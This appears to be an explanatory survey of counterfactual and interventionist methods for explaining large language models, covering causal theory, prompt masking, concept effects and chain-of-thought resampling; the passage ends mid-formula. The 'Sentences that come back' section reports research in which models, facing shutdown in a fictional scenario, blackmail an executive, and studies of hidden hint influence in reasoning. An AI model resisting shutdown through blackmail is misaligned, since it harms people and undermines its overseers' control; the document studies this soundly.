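# Counterfactual and Interventionist Explanations of Large Language Models

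## What it means to explain a model by what would have changed

A counterfactual explanation of a language model's output names a change that would have led to a different output. An interventionist explanation relies on making such changes. Researchers alter one part of the system, let the rest run as before, and take the difference in behaviour as evidence of a cause. People explain ordinary events similarly. Someone who says they were late because they missed the bus implies that they would have been on time if they had caught it. *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines* (Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) uses that example to divide explanation into two tasks, identifying the causes and communicating them.

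Nobody can replay the morning to check the story about the bus, but a language model's operators can run the model again after changing one word of its input text or overwriting one number inside it.

### From a prompt to the next word

A large language model is a program that continues text. Nearly all recent ones are transformers, a type of neural network, and they produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the computation runs roughly like this:

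1. The program splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, which also carries information about the token's position.
2. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. For every token the model computes a "query", a "key" and a "value" vector, and the closer one token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of that earlier token's value flows to the later position. This is how the position of "is" can take in something from "France". The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately, and researchers often describe it as a store of facts.
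3. Both parts add their results to the vector already at that position, so each position has a running total that grows from layer to layer. Researchers call it the residual stream.
4. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

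5. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

If the logit for "Paris" is two points higher than the logit for "Lyon", "Paris" is about 7.4 times as likely to come next. "Lyon" still comes up sometimes, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

A language model computes with two kinds of numbers: weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every prompt, and activations, which the model computes anew for each text. To illustrate the scale, the philosophers Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, cite the largest version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on two trillion tokens.

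Anyone who has the weights can, in principle, write the whole model as one enormous formula. Millière and Buckner argue that such a formula would be useless for explaining why the model gave a particular answer. They make the same complaint about the remark that a language model only predicts the next token. This is true, but it restates the behaviour without identifying which parts of the input and the network were responsible for it.

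### Causes as things one could change

This notion of responsibility comes from the philosopher James Woodward, whose definition Baron (2023) states in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*. Relative to a chosen set of variables, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or the probability distribution of Y, while all the other variables in the set stay fixed. Y may have many such causes. The clause about probability matters for language models because a change of wording that raises the refusal rate from 10% to 30% counts as a cause of refusal, even though most individual runs would have come out the same.

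A standard example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, shows how the definition separates causes from correlations. Falling air pressure moves the needle of a barometer and also brings on a storm. The needle therefore predicts the storm very well. But if someone takes hold of the needle and turns it, the weather stays as it was. With Pearl's "do" notation, which marks a value that somebody has set as opposed to one they have observed:

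$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{reading}) \neq P(\text{storm}), \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{reading})) = P(\text{storm})$$

Setting the needle by hand cuts its link to the air pressure, and the correlation goes with it.

Not every manipulation of X shows whether X causes Y. An experimenter who looks at the sky and then sets a barometer's needle to match will still find the needle and the weather correlated. In a drug trial without a placebo, receiving a pill can help patients even if the drug in it does nothing. Woodward's conditions for an intervention rule out such cases: the intervention alone must determine X, it must affect Y only through X, it must not be caused by something else that affects Y, and it must not change Y's other causes. Experiments on language models have the same problem. Deleting a sentence from a prompt to test whether its content mattered also shortens the prompt,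 and either difference could have changed the answer.

On this account, absences can be causes, which may seem odd. A gardener's failure to water a plant causes its death, and a missing instruction can likewise cause a model's mistake. It may also seem odd that the account is in a sense circular, since all the conditions on an intervention are causal. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that an experimenter needs to know how the intervention works, but need not already know whether X causes Y. This seems right, since otherwise we could hardly learn anything about causes from experiments.

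### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he illustrates the upper two with an example about aspirin and a headache, which easily extends to the lowest level too.

| Level | Question | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do people who take aspirin lose their headaches more often? | $P(y \mid x)$ |
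| Intervention | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? | $P(y \mid do(x))$ |
| Counterfactual | I took aspirin and my headache went. Was it the aspirin? | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ |

The last expression is the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was actually x′ and Y was actually y′.

Pearl holds that we cannot answer questions at one level using only information from the levels below it. Records of who took aspirin do not show what the pill does, since people with milder headaches may be the ones who skip it. Likewise, the results of an intervention may not answer a counterfactual question. Suppose that in a perfect trial, half the patients recover with aspirin and half recover without it. Aspirin might have no effect on anyone, or it might cure half of all people and prolong the headache in the other half. The trial's results would be the same either way. But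 a patient who took the pill and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case and not in the second, and no one can go back and observe the same patient untreated on that occasion.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that Pearl had not justified the boundary between the top two levels, and Pearl replied that the two differ strongly in one technical sense. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) contains formal results that lend some support to doubts about the boundary. According to *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), the unusual structure of language models makes all three levels collapse into one, as long as one conditions only on the root variable, which nothing else in the system causes. Observational and counterfactual probabilities then take the same form, although the former still describe what happened and the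 latter what might have happened.

### Why benchmarks and probes fall short

Most evidence about language models comes from benchmarks, which are standardised sets of test questions, rather than from interventions or counterfactuals. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) lists several problems with benchmarks. Models quickly overtake the human baseline but still make obvious mistakes. Developers tune their systems to the test. Questions and answers also leak into the training data. There is evidence that GPT-4's training data contained solutions to Codeforces programming contest problems, and the model did much worse on problems that had not leaked.

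A test made for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on classic tests of understanding another person's false belief. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories that still required reasoning about a false belief, and performance dropped sharply. Those models are long out of date, but the problem applies to stronger models too, because a model can reach a right answer in more than one way. Millière and Buckner add that a wrong answer does not prove that an ability is absent.

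A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, one could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

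Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that, in Pearl's terms, a probe gives evidence only of association. They cite two results. Probes can reach high accuracy even on labels that researchers assigned at random. A probe can also read parts of speech from BERT, an older language model, with over 97% accuracy, but removing the information that such probes use had little effect on how well BERT predicted words.

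Millière and Buckner hope that interventions can do better. If a pattern of activations represents some feature, as hypothesised, altering the pattern should change the model's behaviour in the predicted way. A false hypothesis has a fair chance of failing this test. Finding a mechanism this way should also give people some control over the model. Millière and Buckner admit that much of the work so far has used toy models, which are easier to interpret.

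In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a researcher overwrites a model's internal state and finds that the model now refuses requests it used to grant. This supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against new attempts to get round the model's refusals. In a pilot study of 50 papers, the same team found that 53.5% of 185 claims used wording stronger than their methods could support, typically "encodes" or "the circuit". The share falls to 47% if one treats the most conventional phrases as harmless. Language models did most of the classifying. The study measured wording and does not imply that the underlying results are wrong.

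### The nearest input with a different answer

The best-known definition of a counterfactual explanation in machine learning grew out of a legal debate over whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people statements such as "The bank refused you a loan because your income was £30,000, and with £45,000 it would have offered you one." They saw it as an advantage that such a statement reveals nothing about the system's internal logic, because a person can act on it or contest it without understanding a neural network.

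Ideally the explanation describes the "closest possible world" in which the decision comes out differently, that is, the nearest input that gets the other output. For a model $f$, an original input $x$ and a desired output $y'$, one looks for the new input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \, (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises inputs whose output misses the target, and the second penalises distance from the original. In practice one solves for $x'$ repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in each feature $k$, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies in the data (its median absolute deviation, or MAD):

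$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

This measure tends to favour explanations that change only a few features.

A hypothetical bank approves a loan when the applicant's income in thousands of pounds, plus ten times their years of employment, is at least 60. An applicant with an income of 40 and one year of employment scores 50, so the bank refuses. Either an income of 50 or a second year of employment would have reversed the decision. By Woodward's definition, both income and employment are causes of the refusal, because changing either one while holding the other fixed is enough to reverse it.

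Which of the two is nearer depends on the distance measure. Suppose the MAD is 20 for income and 5 for years employed. The extra income then adds a distance of 10/20 = 0.5 and the extra year adds 1/5 = 0.2, so the explanation will mention employment. If applicants differ less in their work histories and the MAD for years is 1, the extra year adds 1.0 and the explanation will mention income, even though the bank's rule is the same.

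Wachter and colleagues saw the effect in experiments with a small network that predicted law students' grades. They asked what grade average and entrance exam score would have given an average prediction for a student who had a 3.7 and a 48. With a plain squared distance, the answer was an impossible grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. With the distance above, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4. They add that several different counterfactuals may be more helpful than the single closest one, and that it matters whether a person can change the feature.

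Baron tests the approach against Woodward's definition and concludes that it always gives some causal information, if a group of features can jointly count as a cause. But it may not identify every cause, because the search for the nearest input can miss causes that would need a larger change. A dishonest bank could exploit this by choosing a distance measure that treats any change of race as very distant. Race would then never appear in an explanation, even if it had decided the case. This seems a serious objection wherever the party giving the explanation also chooses the measure.

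The choice is even harder for text, because someone has to decide whether swapping a name changes a prompt less than deleting a sentence does, and whether a "different output" requires a different word or only a shift in the probabilities.

### Four places to make a change

So far we have changed only the application in the loan case. Suppose the bank fitted its rule to records of past loans, and its computer calculates the total of 50 before comparing it with 60. Someone could overwrite the total with 60 just before the comparison, or change the rule so that a year of employment counts for 20 instead of 10, which also brings the total to 60. Or the bank could have fitted its rule to different records and ended up with one that approved this applicant. Each of these changes would reverse the refusal, and each helps explain a different aspect of it. An applicant who learns that an income of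 50 would have been enough has a correct explanation, but it doesn't explain why the rule counts a year of employment as much as ten thousand pounds of income.

An explanation gap is a question that a correct explanation leaves unanswered. The same four kinds of change are possible with a language model, and each might close a different gap.

| What changes | How, in a language model | The gap it might close |
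|---|---|---|
| Input | Reword, add or delete part of the prompt | Which parts of the text the answer depended on |
| Activations | Overwrite internal numbers during a run, for instance with numbers copied from another run | Where in the network, and by what steps, the prompt had its effect |
| Weights | Edit a few of the numbers that training fixed, for instance to change one fact | Which lasting features of the model produce this answer across many prompts |
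| Training history | Train the model again on different data or with a different objective | How the model came to have those weights |

Joshi and colleagues sort interventions in a similar way, but their scheme leaves out changes to training. The four kinds of change differ greatly in what they require. Retraining a large model is so expensive that researchers can seldom do it just to answer a question. Changing activations or weights requires access to the model's internals, which many companies do not give, while changing the prompt requires only the ability to send the model text.

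## Experiments that change the prompt or the written reasoning

Unlike the bank's loan rule, which always gave the same applicant the same yes or no, a language model may return a page of prose that changes from one run to the next.

*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) lists four obstacles to explaining generative AI systems with counterfactuals. The output is open-ended text rather than a decision. Older methods treat the input as an unordered set of features, but word order matters in a prompt. Anyone who deletes a word has to choose what, if anything, replaces it. Finally, the output may change in the same way when the unedited prompt is run again.

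To get from a document to a number, they add a classifier, a second program that rates each output for one characteristic, such as toxicity. They run the prompt $n$ times and combine the ratings, for instance by averaging them:

$$\text{score}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(y_i)$$

Here $S$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is the output of run $i$ and $C$ is the classifier. A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a set of pieces of the prompt whose removal brings the score below a threshold, provided that removing only some of them would not.

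In the first example, the old model GPT-2 wrote 100 stories in response to "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Most, but not all, had negative sentiment. When the word "horrible" was removed, the average sentiment became positive, so "horrible" counts as an explanation of the negative sentiment. Many of the new stories were still negative. Someone who wanted almost no very negative stories would have set a different threshold and got a different explanation, or none.

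The search for explanations runs as follows:

1. Run the original prompt, and stop if its score is not above the threshold.
2. Replace each piece (a word or a sentence) in turn with underscores, run the new prompt several times and record the score.
3. Accept every single piece whose masking brings the score below the threshold.
4. Combine the remaining pieces into sets and test the smallest sets first, starting with the pieces that lowered the score most. Skip any set that contains an explanation already found.
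5. Stop after five explanations or 60 seconds.

Goethals and colleagues tried this on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. They then used OLMo to test whether the explanations were useful on new or rewritten prompts.

| Task | Score and threshold | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Write a news story from a headline | Right-leaning in at least 5 of 10 runs | Headlines full of the 20 words that explanations named most disproportionately: 49.8% right-leaning. Random headlines: 38.3%. The first set with synonyms for those words: 31.4% |
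| Continue a piece of web text | Toxic in at least 5 of 100 runs | New prompts built from words in the explanations: 3.0% toxic. From words in the most toxic prompts: 2.3%. Ordinary prompts: 0.6% |
| Finish a story from a long prompt | Average negative sentiment above 0 over 10 runs | Original prompts: 0.39. With the sentences in the explanations paraphrased: 0.28. With random sentences paraphrased: 0.31 |

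The result on headlines is the most convincing, because the words came from one set of headlines and predicted the slant of stories from another. The toxicity gap between 3.0% and 2.3% could easily be due to chance, since there were only 100 prompts on each side. In the story test, paraphrasing a random sentence produced most of the improvement. That comparison is somewhat biased against the method, since the random sentence was also part of an explanation in 31.6% of cases. The synonym test has no such comparison, so we can't tell how much effect replacing other words would have had.

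### Several explanations for one output

The headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation" led both models to write right-leaning stories in 8 of 10 runs. For OLMo, masking any one of the words "Trump", "Democrat", "accusation", "challenges" or "to" reduced this to 0 or 1. For Llama, masking "RFK" was enough, and so was masking "accusation" and "after" together. Each of these changes fits the definition, so none of the masked words can be the only reason for the slant.

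Suppose a story leans right only if the headline contains both "Trump" and "accusation". Masking either word then removes the lean, so the search returns two explanations of one word each. If either word alone is enough to make the story lean right, masking one changes nothing, and the search returns a single explanation containing both. A reader who sees only one explanation can't tell whether a word was necessary for the output or only completed a combination.

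The number of explanations also depends on where the search stops. Goethals and colleagues limited the search to five explanations per output and found an average of 5.00 for Llama's toxic outputs. Every search therefore hit the limit, and there may have been many more explanations.

Some explanations may be accidents of sampling. If a prompt's true rate of right-leaning stories is 60%, about one in six batches of ten runs will contain fewer than five of them, even when the prompt hasn't been edited. Searching through every word in a headline makes it more likely that at least one edit will seem to have an effect purely by chance.

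Masking a word can also do more than remove it. Llama produced toxic continuations in 9 of 100 runs on one toxicity prompt, about the news site Breitbart and the Confederate flag. Masking the first word, "Under", reduced this to 0, and masking "high" reduced it to 2. It seems unlikely that "Under" made the text toxic. Perhaps the mask, a row of underscores, makes a prompt look like a fill-in exercise, so masking almost any word would have reduced the toxicity. Goethals and colleagues report similar results with a different masking token, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

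Their best reply is to aggregate explanations across many prompts, because an accidental one is unlikely to recur. The words that did recur were the ones that predicted the slant of new stories. The researchers also acknowledge that the method can't explain a model's default behaviour. If a model leans right whatever the prompt, the search will find no edit that changes its slant, which at least suggests that the cause lies in the model and not in the wording.

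### Changing one concept at a time

Researchers often want to know how an attribute of a text, rather than particular words, affects a model's output. For example, they might ask whether praising or criticising the ambiance in a restaurant review changes the star rating a model predicts. Comparing reviews that praise the ambiance with reviews that criticise it won't answer this, because people who liked the ambiance may also have liked the food.

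The quantity of interest is the causal concept effect, which Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, define for a model $f$ and a concept $T$ that changes from $t$ to $t'$:

$$\text{CaCE}_f(T,t,t') = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(T=t')] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(T=t)]$$

To estimate the concept's effect for a single text $x_t$, one writes a version $\tilde{x}_{t'}$ in which only the concept differs and computes $f(\tilde{x}_{t'}) - f(x_t)$. Suppose a model predicts 4.0, 3.5 and 2.0 stars for three reviews that praise the ambiance, and 3.2, 3.3 and 1.9 for versions rewritten to criticise it. The individual effects are −0.8, −0.2 and −0.1, and their average, about −0.37, describes none of the three reviews very well.

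The difficulty is getting the rewritten version. CausaLM, a method that Feder and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoided rewriting. It trained a second copy of the language model to lose information about one concept while keeping information about related concepts, and then compared predictions made with and without the lost information. Each concept required new training.

By 2023 language models could rewrite the text. Gat and colleagues tell the model which concept to change and which confounders to hold fixed, meaning the concepts that influence both the changed concept and the prediction. They take both from a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. The rewrite should let other things change. If bad service would make a reviewer complain about the price, a rewrite that keeps the comments on price unchanged misses part of the effect of bad service.

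They also offer matching as an alternative to writing a new review. Matching searches a collection for a real review that differs in the chosen concept but is otherwise similar. It is up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting, and the text is natural because a person wrote it, but the review may also differ in ways that nobody labelled. In tests with 24 concept changes and five models, rewriting worked very well, their matching method beat the other matching methods, and averaging over several counterfactuals improved every method.

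Gat and colleagues also prove a theorem about "order-faithful" explanations, which rank one concept above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect. Explanations from approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. Any method that uses only observed data will fail in some situation, because a hidden common cause can reverse the true order without changing the observed data. The theorem is a good argument for intervening, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the causal graph and the rewrites. If a rewrite meant to change the ambiance also makes the review angrier, the measured effect combines both changes.

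*LIBERTy* (2026) checks such methods against known counterfactuals. A causal model sets the concepts, and a language model run without randomness turns them into text. Changing one concept and rerunning the process gives the true counterfactual, but the texts are synthetic.

### Chains of edits and causal graphs

Concept effects measure how much each attribute matters, but not how the attributes relate to each other. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) try to map the whole causal graph, from the text through the concepts to the model's answer.

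The model first classifies a set of texts, such as patients' descriptions of migraine, sinusitis or influenza. It then proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, and labels each text by the classes that each concept supports. "Headache", for example, might support migraine and sinusitis but not influenza.

The original texts cover few combinations of concepts, so the method adds more through chains of edits. In one example, a patient has a strong headache that gets worse in the light. The model rewrites the text to weaken the link between light sensitivity and migraine, and the new version says only that the headache started this morning. It then labels the new text, and the method accepts the edit if the target concept has changed as intended and few others have:

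$$\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[\phi_j(\tilde{x}) \neq \phi_j(x)] \leq \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \in \{1, 2\}$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the label for concept $j$, and $i$ is the concept to be changed. A failed edit goes back to the model with the reason it failed, up to five times. Each chain goes through all the concepts 11 times, and each edit builds on the earlier ones. A causal discovery algorithm then infers a graph from the enlarged set of texts.

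Nobody knows the true graph, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues test a graph by checking how well the concepts it marks as direct causes of an answer predict that answer. The table compares the accuracy of these concepts with the average accuracy of sets that leave out at least one of them.

| Model | Disease diagnosis (1,448 texts) | Film reviews (2,096) | Choosing the better of two replies (395) |
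|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 67% vs 61% | 80% vs 77% | 79% vs 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% vs 59% | 84% vs 78% | 83% vs 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% vs 56% | 80% vs 75% | 64% vs 62% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% | 50% |

The graph's choice did better in every case, by two to eight points. Adding the edited texts also improved predictions on texts held back for testing. On the synthetic medical texts, the three models used similar concepts but connected them differently. On the film reviews, the concepts differed as well.

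This evidence is weaker than it may appear. Predicting an answer tests association, the lowest of Pearl's three levels, and a concept that merely accompanies a real cause can also predict well. A more direct test would change a supposed cause, hold the other concepts fixed and see whether the answer changes. Another weakness is that the model under study names the concepts, labels the texts, writes the edits and supplies the labels that decide whether an edit passes, so a mistake in its labels can survive every stage. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest human audits or checks by other models. The graph describes how a model's answers relate to the labels it gives when asked for them, but the model may not use those concepts when it simply classifies a text.

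### Resampling the chain of thought

Many models write a chain of thought before they answer. They continue from this text, so an experimenter can edit it much like a prompt.

An older way to find the important steps was to interrupt the reasoning after each sentence and force the model to answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method can miss an important step. If the model always does some necessary calculation near the end, a forced answer will be wrong at every earlier point, even after the sentence that made the calculation inevitable.

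They use resampling instead. For each sentence $S_i$, they keep the text before it and let the model continue 100 times, writing a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. They also let it continue 100 times with $S_i$ kept. Many of the new sentences repeat the old one in other words, so they keep only the runs in which $T_i$ differs in meaning, as measured by a separate program that turns sentences into vectors. The importance of the sentence is the difference between the two distributions of final answers:

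$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big], \qquad D_{KL}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

$A$ is the answer with the sentence and $A'$ is the answer without it. If the answers split evenly between two options without the sentence and 90 to 10 with it, the importance is about 0.51. The importance is zero if the two distributions are identical.

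This causal comparison is unusually free of confounding. Once the earlier text is fixed, only chance determines which sentence comes next, so no hidden common cause can link the sentence to the answer. But the random draws differ between runs, so the result describes the distribution of answers, not what one particular run would have produced.

In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that reached the right answer, 19, kept falling. In sentence 13 the model set out to convert the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point does not reveal this rise, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

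Across 20 reasoning texts from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps influenced the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Resampling can measure a sentence's influence only if the answer varies.

### Sentences that come back

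*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering single steps of the written reasoning was uninformative, because the model could still recover the answer from the rest.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) remove a sentence from a model's written reasoning. If its content reappears later, they resample from that point, and they repeat this until it no longer does. The number of attempts is the sentence's resilience. They then measure the sentence's importance using only the runs in which its content never returned.

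They applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI system learns that an executive will shut it down and that he is having an affair. Four open models sometimes responded with blackmail. Their reasoning included sentences about their own survival, which many readers would take as the motive. These sentences were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts, and removing them barely affected the outcome. Their importance was 0.001 to 0.003, which for a nearly even two-way choice means a shift of about two to four percentage points. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

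The finding about survival is valuable because it contradicts the obvious reading of the text. Macar and colleagues call it a null result, not proof that self-preservation plays no role inside the model. The finding about plans is harder to interpret, because runs in which no plan to expose the affair reappears are almost certain to be runs without blackmail. Selecting runs by what happens after the edit also makes the comparison less clean than the simpler one.

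Macar and colleagues also tested whether the source of the replacement matters. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options into the reasoning. Some were handwritten or taken from other contexts, and others were sentences the model itself had produced at that point in some of its runs. The handwritten and borrowed sentences had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail, while the model's own sentences reduced it by up to 100%. Editing a chain of thought by hand can therefore make the reasoning look less influential than it is. But a doubtful sentence in the model's own words may also introduce a new plan, which may account for some of its greater effect.

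Text that a model did not write can sometimes affect its answer when inserted into its reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three open models and counted how often an expected element still appeared in the answer, over 45,000 generations in all. As the title indicates, the hints affected the answers.

Resampling can also trace influences that the reasoning never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and collected 40 chains of thought that ended in the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of each chain, then the first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and ran the model 100 times from each point. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they included more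 sentences. No single sentence contained the error. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, including whether to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint.

They found something similar when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants whose résumés were identical except for the name. The reasoning almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender as a reason. Yet the sentences that appeared more often for one group tended to push the decision in that group's direction, though the correlation was modest (r = 0.25). A statistical model attributed 77.5% of the difference between Black women and white men to which sentences appeared. That figure comes from correlations across runs rather than resampling, so it deserves less weight.

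### How rare decisive steps are

When two rates are near 50% and each is measured from 100 continuations, the difference between them has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Many of the small rises and falls along a chain of thought may therefore be noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) confirmed this by drawing up to 1,000 continuations per position. The measured rates then varied smoothly along the chain, except at a few "forking points" where the answers changed suddenly. The noise was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, as expected if it came from sampling alone.

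To reduce the number of samples needed, Bigelow and colleagues first find the likely forks and then average over neighbouring positions between them. With 30 samples per position, this was as accurate as having about three times as many, but it did slightly worse than the raw data at the largest forks.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object to the measure in *Thought Anchors* itself. It shows that the answers changed but not in which direction, it can grow because of shifts among irrelevant answers, and it becomes unstable when the model rarely writes anything different. They propose the "advantage" of a step, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

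$$A(s,a) = P(\text{original answer} \mid s, a) - P(\text{original answer} \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next step. In one geometry problem, two steps began with the thought that there might be an error. The first was about the problem setup and changed nothing. The second was about the coordinates of one point and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

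Such steps are rare. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it very probably changes the probability by more than ten percentage points. In Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model they tested, only 1.8% of steps were consequential without its extended "thinking" mode, and fewer were with it. When the final answer was correct, other language models that read the reasoning could not reliably pick out these steps, even after training for the task.

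A step can also look decisive because the experiment limits the length of each continuation. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, studied cases in which a model suddenly begins to succeed from some point in its reasoning. When each continuation has a fixed number of tokens, the model may succeed only because the remaining work has become short enough to fit. Bulut compared continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total token budget, on 89 mathematics problems and two small models. Only 1 of the 178 problem-model pairs qualified as a case where the earlier reasoning gave the model something that a fresh start could not. Continuing still beat starting again in all nine cases that allowed an exact comparison, but fresh attempts usually succeeded too when given a larger budget.

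This matters less when comparing neighbouring sentences, because the remaining work hardly changes between them. But it weakens claims about a moment of insight that are based only on a rising curve.

The computation that resampling requires remains a serious limit. A chain of thought of 144 sentences, the average in *Thought Anchors*, needs about 14,400 continuations at 100 per sentence. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) avoid generating new text. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they estimate how much each unit of the reasoning affects the probability of what follows, and the number of passes through the model grows only in proportion to the number of units. Investigators of real incidents can also use resampling, though they have less control over the setting than these experimenters.

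Even perfectly measured, resampling doesn't show what happens inside the network. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression correctly from every starting point. A step that works out part of the expression may be logically necessary, but its advantage is zero because the model would have answered correctly without it. This is probably common in stronger models. With thinking mode on, the share of responses in which Qwen3-1.7B was already likely to answer correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. In those cases, the estimated chance of a correct answer barely changes from step to step, and whatever settled the answer happened in the activations before the model wrote the first step.

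## Counterfactual explanations given by the models themselves

Asking a model what would have made it answer differently takes much less computation than searching for an edit that changes the answer, which can require hundreds of runs. The model's reply is a counterfactual explanation, and anyone who can send the model text can check it by making the proposed change and running the model again.

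### Asking, then checking

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, turned this into a test with three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The researchers name a different answer and ask the model to rewrite the question so that it would give that answer.
3. The model answers the rewritten question afresh, with no record of the earlier exchange. The explanation is valid if the model now gives the answer the researchers named.

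In one example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly worked out that a box of sweets and brownies weighed 16 pounds. When asked for a version of the problem with the answer 25, the model changed the first weight in the story from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the model answered 26 when it solved the problem from scratch.

The study tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six tasks. The table gives the median share of valid explanations, with the lowest and highest models' shares in brackets.

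| Task | Run afresh | With the earlier exchange in view |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical decisions, such as whether to grant a loan | 84% (33–90%) | 67% (9–90%) |
| Whether a person in census data earns over $50,000 | 53% (0–100%) | 99% (0–100%) |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 82% (65–88%) | 94% (35–100%) |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94% (42–99%) | 86% (32–100%) |
| Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 72% (23–91%) | 86% (29–98%) |
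| School mathematics problems | 4% (0–13%) | 54% (17–86%) |

Both the high and the low rates are weak evidence about the models' self-knowledge. A model can reverse the sentiment of a film review by writing a different review, and the valid rewrites differed from the originals by 42% to 80% of their length. In the mathematics task, the models had to answer without written working, so many failures may just be arithmetic errors.

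The last column is more informative. Mistral Small 24B went from 0% to 86% on the same mathematics problems when it could see the earlier exchange, presumably because it repeated the target number. On the hypothetical decisions, seeing the exchange made five of the seven models less consistent. So a user who asks a chatbot to confirm its explanation in the same conversation doesn't learn what the chatbot would have done with the changed input alone.

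Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also asked the model to name the parts of the text that had led to its answer and then to alter only those. The effect varied. For Llama 3.3 70B on the hypothetical decisions, the share of valid counterfactuals fell from 90% to 47%, so altering the parts the model had named often did not change its decision.

### Edits that are too large or too small

Suppose a model rates a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease, and a clinician asks it what would have made the rating low. The reply "a blood pressure of 110" is useful if the model would have given a low rating at 110 but not at 130.

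Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested both conditions. They built three small datasets, about incomes, house prices and heart disease, which contained every combination of two to four features. By running a model on every entry, they got a complete map of its decisions and could look up the nearest entry with the opposite answer. They then measured how far the model's own suggestion overshot it:

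$$\text{excess distance} = d(z, z') - d(z, z_M)$$

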